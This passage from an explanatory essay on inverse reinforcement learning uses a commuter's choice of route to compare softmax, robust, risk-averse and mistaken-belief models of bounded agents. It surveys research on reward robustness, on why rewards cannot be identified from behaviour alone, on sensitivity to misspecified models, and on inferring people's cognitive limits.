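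The hedge fails here because its shape depends on the commuter's habit. Under it, the commuter takes the back road on 22.6% of mornings, although that road is worth nothing in any traffic. A default policy that favoured the tunnel would have protected the commuter better, but choosing it would require knowing in advance which route was safe.

A stronger charge doesn't solve this problem. Halving β to 0.5 doubles every change the opponent can make, so the guarantee covers more cases, but it still doesn't cover a loss on the bridge alone. The guaranteed payoff also falls from 1.27 to 0.84.

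An entropy bonus and a KL penalty with a uniform default both lead to plain softmax, but they imply different opponents and therefore different robustness guarantees. At β = 1, the opponent under the KL penalty lowers the bridge's payoff by 0.75 and raises the tunnel's by 0.25 and the back road's by 2.25. Under the entropy bonus, the opponent raises all three, by 0.35, 1.35 and 3.35 respectively. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that the opponent implied by an entropy bonus can never lower a payoff, and that its budget doesn't allow it to leave the original payoffs unchanged. They therefore recommend KL divergence for studying robustness.

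### Rewards and transitions

These results extend to planning over many steps, but mostly for errors in the rewards. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) covers objectives that are concave functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state, such as total reward plus an entropy bonus, or similarity to an expert's behaviour. It proves that maximising any such objective is equivalent to maximising reward against an opponent who can change the rewards but is penalised for doing so. The opponent cannot change the transition probabilities.

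They also prove that the resulting policy is optimal for the rewards that the opponent finally chooses. With a KL penalty, however, every other policy is also optimal for those rewards, because the opponent makes all the actions in each state equally good.

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) also considered some changes in transitions. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) object in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that this result applies only to particular sets of transitions and gives a bound instead of an exact equivalence. The result also covers errors in rewards and errors in transitions separately, so it doesn't show how well the policy would cope with both at once. Eysenbach and Levine also suggested that a stronger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues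 trace this surprising conclusion to the use of entropy, and reach the opposite conclusion with KL divergence.

Derman and colleagues work in the other direction, starting with the errors that worry the agent and deriving the penalty that protects against them. Suppose the agent thinks that the squares of its errors in the rewards for a state's actions sum to at most α². The penalty on a policy π is then α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This penalty is highest for a policy that always takes the same action and lowest for one that takes all actions equally often.

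With α = 1, the commuter still does best by always taking the bridge. With α = 2, the best policy is to take the bridge on 69% of mornings and the tunnel on 31%, which guarantees 1.18, compared with 1 for always taking the bridge. The commuter never takes the back road, because this charge doesn't depend on habit.

Errors in the transition probabilities require another penalty. It must depend on the values of the states the agent might reach as well as on the policy, because the harm these errors do depends on those values. If the errors in a state's transition probabilities have a total size of at most α_P, measured in the same way, the extra penalty is α_P γ‖v‖‖π‖, where v lists the values of all the states. This formula is convenient but too conservative. It allows errors that make the probabilities add up to more or less than 1, so it penalizes the agent even if every next state has the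 same value and errors that keep the total at 1 would do no harm.

The advantage is speed. On a grid of 25 squares, Derman and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds. A standard robust method that solves a minimisation problem at each step took 54.8 seconds and gave the same values. Their proof that the calculation converges requires the transition errors to be small, and the limit becomes stricter as the agent looks further ahead.

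They also find a set of reward errors that reproduces the KL charge, but it differs from the set Brekelmans and colleagues describe. In the commuter's case, their set allows the bridge to lose up to 1.734 and the tunnel up to 0.734, while the back road must gain at least 1.266. These limits change with the commuter's policy. The budget of Brekelmans and colleagues depends on the habit and β but not on the policy, and it allows more combinations of errors. Since both sets lead to the same charge, we can't tell from the charge alone which errors an agent is worried about.

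### Different agents behind one formula

Even the sign of β has no fixed psychological meaning if the modeller is free to choose the utilities. Ortega and colleagues show that a modeller can replace β with any other non-zero value β′ and keep the same choice probabilities and certainty equivalent. Each utility U only has to become

U′ = F + (β/β′)(U − F).

For the commuter with the back-road habit, changing β from 1 to −1 turns the route values of 3, 2 and 0 into −0.47, 0.53 and 2.53. An enemy who started from the same habit and picked the commuter's route to make the new payoff low would choose the bridge, tunnel and back road with the same probabilities as before. The same method works on decision trees. Ortega and colleagues note that it can turn a cautious minimax problem into one in which the agent takes a harmful action, hoping that the environment will save it.

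The models can describe different agents even when the utilities and choice probabilities are the same. Suppose three commuters each take the bridge, the tunnel and the back road with probabilities 0.566, 0.208 and 0.226. The first has to search for good routes, and the effort is equivalent to losing 0.849 points, which reduces the average payoff from 2.115 to 1.266. The second knows the route values but fears that someone will tamper with them. If nobody does, this commuter averages 2.115. The third misjudges the routes at random each morning, with Gumbel errors and a bias towards familiar roads. This commuter doesn't search or fear tampering, and also averages 2.115.

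Suppose a free app shows the correct average value of every route. The searching commuter and the one who misjudges routes should both start taking the bridge every day. The fearful commuter already knew those averages, so the app gives them no reason to change.

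## Can an observer tell which limit produced a choice?

Suppose the back road is closed and a commuter takes the tunnel on 98% of mornings, although the bridge has a 0.25 chance of a jam according to the city's records. The bridge is worth 3 by those records, and the tunnel is worth 2. The commuter may distrust the records, dislike risk, know about jams that the records miss, or enjoy driving through the tunnel.

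All of these explanations can fit the same choices. If β is 3, a softmax commuter who thinks the tunnel is better by 1.31 points takes it on 98% of mornings. A robust planner with κ = 2 values the bridge at 0.69, which is 1.31 less than the tunnel. Someone who puts the chance of a jam at 0.83 also values the bridge at 0.69. Someone who accepts the records but enjoys the tunnel enough to value it at 4.31 also prefers it by 1.31 points.

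### Distrust or dislike of risk?

Distrust and risk aversion are especially hard to tell apart. A robust planner with a KL penalty ranks gambles by E_q[−exp(−κu)], because the logarithm in its formula doesn't change the order of the options. This is also the expected utility of someone who fully trusts q and whose utility from a payoff u is −exp(−κu).

At κ = 2, this utility is −1 for a payoff of 0, −0.018 for a payoff of 2 and −0.0003 for a payoff of 4. Going from 0 to 2 raises utility about 55 times as much as going from 2 to 4. A commuter with this utility avoids the bridge even if they fully trust the records.

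No number of choices among gambles on the same traffic can show an observer which commuter is distrustful and which dislikes risk. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help them. If the distrust comes from a lack of evidence, a year of reliable traffic counts should bring the distrustful commuter back to the bridge, but it would not help the one who dislikes risk.

### What a softmax observer would conclude

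An observer who assumes softmax over the true average values can explain these choices only by changing the payoffs. If the observer knows that β is 3 and that the bridge is worth 3, they will infer that the tunnel is worth 4.31. That estimate is correct only for the commuter who enjoys the tunnel. A navigation app built on it would send all the commuters through the tunnel even when a camera showed that the bridge was clear, because 4.31 is more than the 4 that a clear bridge is worth.

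False beliefs lead to a similar mistake. Suppose another commuter takes the bridge on 95% of mornings because they believe the chance of a jam is 0.25, when it is really 0.6. An observer who knows the true chance, and assumes that the commuter does too, concludes that the bridge is worth 3 on average. The observer then infers that a clear crossing is worth 7.5, when its true value to the commuter is 4. An app using the inferred value would recommend the bridge until the chance of a jam passed 0.73, although the commuter would be better off in the tunnel once it passed 0.5.

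More data makes this observer more confident but not more accurate. If the observer starts out thinking 4 and 7.5 equally likely, each trip over the bridge multiplies the odds on 7.5 by 4.1. After ten such trips in a row, the observer favours 7.5, the wrong value, by more than a million to one, while someone who had never watched the commuter would still give the right value an even chance.

### Can behaviour alone separate goals from flaws?

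Inverse reinforcement learning is the inference of rewards from behaviour. The observers above went wrong because they assumed a particular way of planning, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes nothing about planning cannot infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every reward function, some planner produces the observed policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some compatible reward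 function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which choice is best, and watching an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. Watching a flawed agent in more environments may not help, since two pairs can agree on every choice. Asking the commuter about their goals doesn't avoid the problem either, because answering is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume the answer is honest and well informed.

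Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. For a commuter who always takes the bridge, three absurd descriptions are very short:

- The commuter wants nothing, and the planner always outputs "bridge".
- The commuter gets a point for doing whatever they in fact do, and maximises points.
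- The commuter gets a point for doing anything else, and minimises points.

Any correct description of the commuter includes a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward gives the policy. A few extra lines of code then turn the policy into any of the three absurd descriptions, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest correct one.

A similar argument shows that reversing the commuter's goals can leave the behaviour unchanged. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour will still fit it if we change the sign of every reward and make the planner pursue the opposite of its reward, and the program is hardly longer. Yet a commuter who likes short journeys wants an app to find the fastest route, while one who hates them but keeps taking them by mistake wants the slowest.

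How much these results show depends on how much the descriptions differ in length, which in turn depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that in some contrived languages the description people would find reasonable would be by far the shortest. They only conjecture that it is considerably longer than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases have many particular details. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full description has to specify by how much. But the argument about reversed goals doesn't need the conjecture, since it applies to any description, including the reasonable one.

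One reply is that biases may be the best use of limited computation, which would make some planners more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this idea is extremely difficult to apply in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly evolution's goals. Another reply is that people judge each other's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour, which the two call normative assumptions. For example, people might assume that a driver who swears at a traffic jam did not want to be in it.

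They hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data, will determine the rest. This seems the right lesson to draw from the theorem, which rules out inference without assumptions about planning but doesn't establish how accurate those assumptions have to be.

### How much error can a model tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study an observer who has unlimited data but the wrong model of the agent. They judge the inferred reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

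By the weaker standard, a softmax model tolerates a lot of error about the agent's choice rule. It correctly identifies the best policies whenever the agent takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often. Suppose all three routes are open and an ε-greedy commuter takes the bridge on 93.3% of mornings and each of the others on 3.3%. A softmax observer with β = 1 infers that the bridge is better than either alternative by 3.33 points. The observer gets the size of the gap wrong but is right that the bridge is the best route.

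An observer who uses the softmax model can meet the stronger standard only if the model is right about everything except the value of β, since a wrong β only rescales the rewards. The observer of the ε-greedy commuter infers that the tunnel and the back road are equally good. If the bridge closed, an app based on this inference might send the commuter down the back road, which is worth 2 less than the tunnel.

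The optimality model, which assumes that agents always act optimally, tolerates no error by either standard. It treats every action an agent takes as one of the best available, so a single trip through the tunnel implies that the tunnel is as good as the bridge. Even when the model is correct, it cannot recover the full ranking, because a perfect commuter takes the bridge whether the tunnel is worth 2 or 0. A model based on the soft Bellman equation falls between the two. It tolerates a wrong weight on entropy, but an agent that follows the equation can take a worse action most of the time, like the one that preferred the room with 100 worthless options.

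None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities by either standard. The standards seem too strict, since an inferred reward might fail because of a trivial difference. Skalse and Abate themselves expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite orders). In all three models, if the observer has the discount factor or the transition probabilities even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one, which Skalse and Abate consider very large.

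For example, suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.9 can borrow 1,000 points today and repay 1,111 tomorrow. The repayment is worth 0.9 × 1,111 = 1,000 today, so the person is indifferent and accepts half the time. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 calculates a loss of 11 points, and can explain the acceptances only by supposing that the person gets 11 points of enjoyment from borrowing itself. An assistant with that belief would accept a loan of 100 points with a repayment of 115, which would leave the person 3.5 points worse off. If the original loan and repayment were 100 times as large, the observer would infer about 1,100 points of enjoyment.

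Tiny errors in the agent's observed behaviour can be even worse. A commuter with β = 1 takes the bridge 50.5% of the time if they prefer it by 0.02 points, and 49.5% of the time if they prefer the tunnel by the same amount. A change of one percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference, a distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including softmax, has this weakness.

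Choice data cannot determine the scale of β, so they cannot show how much this commuter loses by choosing the wrong route. In the example the loss is only 0.02 points a day, which seems harmless. But if β is really 0.01, the same choice frequencies imply a loss of 2 points a day, which is serious.

The two papers are consistent because their results cover different kinds of errors and different parts of the policy ranking. The earlier result applies to agents who take the best action more often than any other, and it guarantees only that the observer gets the best policies right in the environment where the agents were watched. The later result allows errors that change which action is most common, and it measures the whole ranking of policies. Softmax is still a safer assumption than perfect optimality. But the earlier guarantee doesn't cover the commuter who takes the bridge because of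 a false belief, or the one who avoids it out of distrust, since neither usually takes the route with the highest true average.

### When the error stays small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, they can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the observer's model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by supposing that people with a particular reward are far more likely to take actions almost identical to those in the data. If someone left home at 7:42 and 10 seconds, the construction raises the probability of departures within a tiny interval around that moment. This hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it completely changes how the observer should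 interpret the data.

Hong and colleagues regard such people as unlikely, and add conditions that exclude them. If θ\* is a list of numbers describing the true reward and θ̃ is the inferred list, then

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × (average KL divergence of the person's policy from the model).

The average is over the situations the person actually encounters. The observer infers θ̃ by maximum likelihood, and exactly one reward must fit the data best under the true model. The other main condition, strong log-concavity, requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes, for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

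Let θ be the bridge's advantage over the tunnel. If θ is between −3 and 3, softmax with β = 1 satisfies the condition with c = 0.045. Suppose the true advantage is 1 and the commuter's β is really 0.8. With plenty of data, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers an advantage of 0.8, an error of 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.0042 nats, which gives an error bound of 0.43, more than twice the actual error.

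This example also shows why the two groups disagree. Hong and colleagues count the difference between 1 and 0.8 as an error, whereas Skalse and Abate count it as zero because the commuter's ranking of policies is the same. For the commuter whose actual and inferred preferences are 0.02 in opposite directions, the squared error is only 0.0016, but Skalse and Abate's distance is at its maximum. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared error for this reason, and also object that real data rarely have a unique best-fitting reward.

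They also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition, with some justification. Even softmax fails it if θ has no limits, because the curve flattens out as one route becomes much better than the other. A commuter who follows softmax but picks at random on one morning in ten fails it even when θ is between −3 and 3. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, and warn that relying on the bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inferences.

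They also bound the KL divergence itself when the person uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. These bounds require a limit on the size of rewards, and that limit would cap the error in the loan example. But the bounds can be very loose. For the three-route commuter with payoffs up to 4, confusing a discount factor of 0.9 with 0.91 gives a bound of 26.7 nats. A divergence that large would allow the model to assign a probability of about 1 in 400 billion to an action the commuter always takes. The true divergence is zero, because discounting has no effect on the daily choice of route.

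The experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In three grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who either underestimated the 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the policy divergence. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow properly for gravity and often crashed short of a distant pad. The observer's estimate of the goal improved steadily as its model of the player moved from a near-optimal one towards one trained to imitate these people.

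Each of these experiments had only one unknown number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the pad. That leaves little room for the large, cancelling rewards that caused trouble in the loan example. The results therefore support reward inference when the observer already knows most of what the person might want, but they provide less evidence about inferring a person's values from scratch.

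### When a bias helps the observer

An observer can sometimes learn more from a noisy agent than from a perfectly rational one. When all three routes are open, the benchmark commuter's choices show only that the tunnel isn't the best route. A softmax commuter with β = 1 takes the tunnel 26% of the time if it is worth 2 and 4.5% of the time if it is worth 0.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how general this is. They altered parts of the Bellman equation to simulate eight kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. The simulated people acted in 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer who knew the exact bias then inferred the reward by Bayes' rule from up to 30 steps of behaviour.

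Seven of the eight biases, at one or more strengths, led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses. Strong optimism helped most, followed by treating the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and then by softmax with β = 10. Chan and colleagues explain that a bias can make behaviour depend more on the reward. In their driving example, a rational driver merges the same way whatever speed they prefer, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake.

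These results used the best strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The observer also needs to know about the bias. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who treated systematically biased people as noisily rational could make worse inferences than one who ignored the behaviour and kept the prior, as with the commuter who falsely believed in the bridge. An observer who assumed the right kind of bias but only roughly the right strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality.

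### Inferring the limit itself

A wrong model of the person can do harm, so an observer could try to infer the person's limits as well as their goals. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, do this for false beliefs about how the world works. They first observe people performing tasks with known rewards. Their method assumes that people follow the soft Bellman equation under their own beliefs, and it finds the believed transition probabilities that make the observed actions most likely. It then uses those beliefs to infer goals in new tasks.

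For the commuter, the method might start with a game in which the bridge pays 4 if clear and the alternative pays a sure amount that the researcher varies. If the commuter switches to the alternative once it pays more than 3, they must believe the chance of a jam is 0.25. After adding this belief to the model, the observer would correctly infer from the commuter's everyday trips that a clear crossing is worth 4, not 7.5.

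In a larger problem, one task is not enough to identify a player's beliefs. If the only goal is to reach a flag, an observer can explain any key press by supposing that the player expects it to lead to the flag. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals and look for one set of beliefs that explains the actions in all of them. They also try assuming that the player can be wrong only about which control does what.

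In simulations, standard reward inference failed when it assumed the person knew the true dynamics, but succeeded when it used the beliefs this method had inferred. When 12 people played Lunar Lander, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. The researchers' system then worked out where each player was trying to go and chose the controls to take the lander there.

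The method still assumes that people plan well given their beliefs. The distrustful commuter with κ = 2 would switch to the alternative once its reward exceeded 0.69, and an observer using the method would infer that the commuter believes the chance of a jam is 0.83. Known rewards help an observer find false beliefs only if the observer is right about how the person uses those beliefs.

A more flexible approach is to learn the planner from data as well. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this by fitting an adjustable planner to people's behaviour. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planner with an adjustable, approximate one lost much more accuracy than learning gained. The paper recommends a compromise between learning everything and building in known biases.

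Recent methods mostly follow that advice by specifying one kind of limit and estimating its strength. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a person who chooses well given what they remember, but whose memories fade or change. They test this in a maze where the person sees an object at the start and must later turn towards the matching exit. The observer simulates many memories for each level of forgetfulness and gives more weight to the levels that would have produced the person's actions. It recovered the true level in fewer than 100 steps. An assistant can use the estimate to decide whether to give a subtle reminder or tell the person what to do. However, the people were simulated, and the observer already knew the maze and the kind of memory failure.

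Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied people whose planning depth may change from moment to moment. They trained several planners with the same reward but different planning depths, then estimated how much weight to give each planner in each situation. For 52 people crossing a simulated road, the method predicted the next action with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway, the accuracies were 71.8% and 62.9%.

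Some of this gain may come from the flexibility of combining several planners, whether or not people vary their foresight in this way. The inferred reward was also consistent with the standard method's, so the better predictions did not much change the estimate of what people wanted. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on the inferred planning depth correlated with self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which is some independent evidence that the measures are meaningful.

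A person may also reject a good suggestion because it takes too much effort to check. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program. They start from the free-energy rule, with a default that leans further towards rejection as the change gets larger. The chance that the user accepts is

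1 / (1 + exp(−β[gain − ρg(d)])),

where d is the size of the change, g(d) is how hard a change of that size is to check, and ρ is how much this difficulty deters the user. A single rejection could mean a small gain or a high ρ.

To learn ρ, the assistant should suggest changes that the user will probably reject. Suppose β = 1, ρ = 0.5, and a change of size d has gain d and difficulty g(d) = d². The user then accepts a change of size 2 half the time and a change of size 3 only 18% of the time, but the response to the larger change gives about three times as much information about ρ. Small changes are easy for everyone to check, and very large ones are almost certain to fail, so responses to either reveal little about ρ. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on how gains and difficulty grow, the most informative change is one the user accepts less than half the time. In simulations,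 an assistant that planned for what it would learn did better than simpler ones when the difficulty of checking was the main obstacle.

### Which data could separate the explanations?

An observer can likewise test the commuter who takes the tunnel on 98% of mornings in situations where the explanations predict different behaviour. The table also includes a commuter who knows the bridge is better but has an extremely strong tunnel habit. The lottery pays 4 with a known probability of 0.75 and otherwise nothing.

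| Reason for taking the tunnel | All payoffs are a tenth as large | A sign shows that the bridge is clear | The lottery or a sure 2 | Enough extra time to triple β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust, κ = 2 | Bridge | Bridge | Lottery | Tunnel |
| Dislike of risk | Bridge | Bridge | Sure 2 | Tunnel |
| Belief in a jam chance of 0.83 | Tunnel | Bridge | Lottery | Tunnel |
| Enjoyment of the tunnel | Tunnel | Tunnel | Lottery | Tunnel |
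| Habit | Tunnel | Tunnel | Lottery | Bridge |

Each row has a different pattern, so the four tests together identify the reason. The lottery separates distrust from dislike of risk because its odds are known, whereas the chance of a jam is only an estimate. But a distrustful commuter who also doubts the odds the researcher gives will take the sure 2 and look risk-averse.

Noise makes some of the tests slow. When payoffs are a tenth as large and β is still 3, the distrustful commuter takes the bridge only about 55% of the time and the one who expects more jams about 40%, so telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take around 90 trips. The test with the sign needs far fewer trips because the differences in value on those mornings are larger.

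Telling the commuter the true chance of a jam also helps separate the explanations for why they take the bridge on 95% of mornings when that chance is 0.6. If they choose the bridge because of a false belief about the chance, they should switch to the tunnel. If they really value a clear crossing at 7.5, they will stay on the bridge because its average value to them is still 3.

Changing the menu is more useful for telling kinds of noise apart. If the bridge closes, the ε-greedy commuter takes the tunnel 95% of the time, but an observer who had fitted softmax to the earlier choices would expect an even split between the tunnel and the back road. Adding an option can also reveal inattention if it makes people choose an existing option more often, as in Dean and Neligh's first experiment.

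These tests can only distinguish between explanations the observer has listed. Someone might enjoy the tunnel except when the payoffs are small or a sign shows that the bridge is clear, and this person's choices in the table would exactly match the distrustful commuter's. Further tests could rule out that particular preference, but not every preference of this kind. The observer eventually has to reject the remaining ones as implausible, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.
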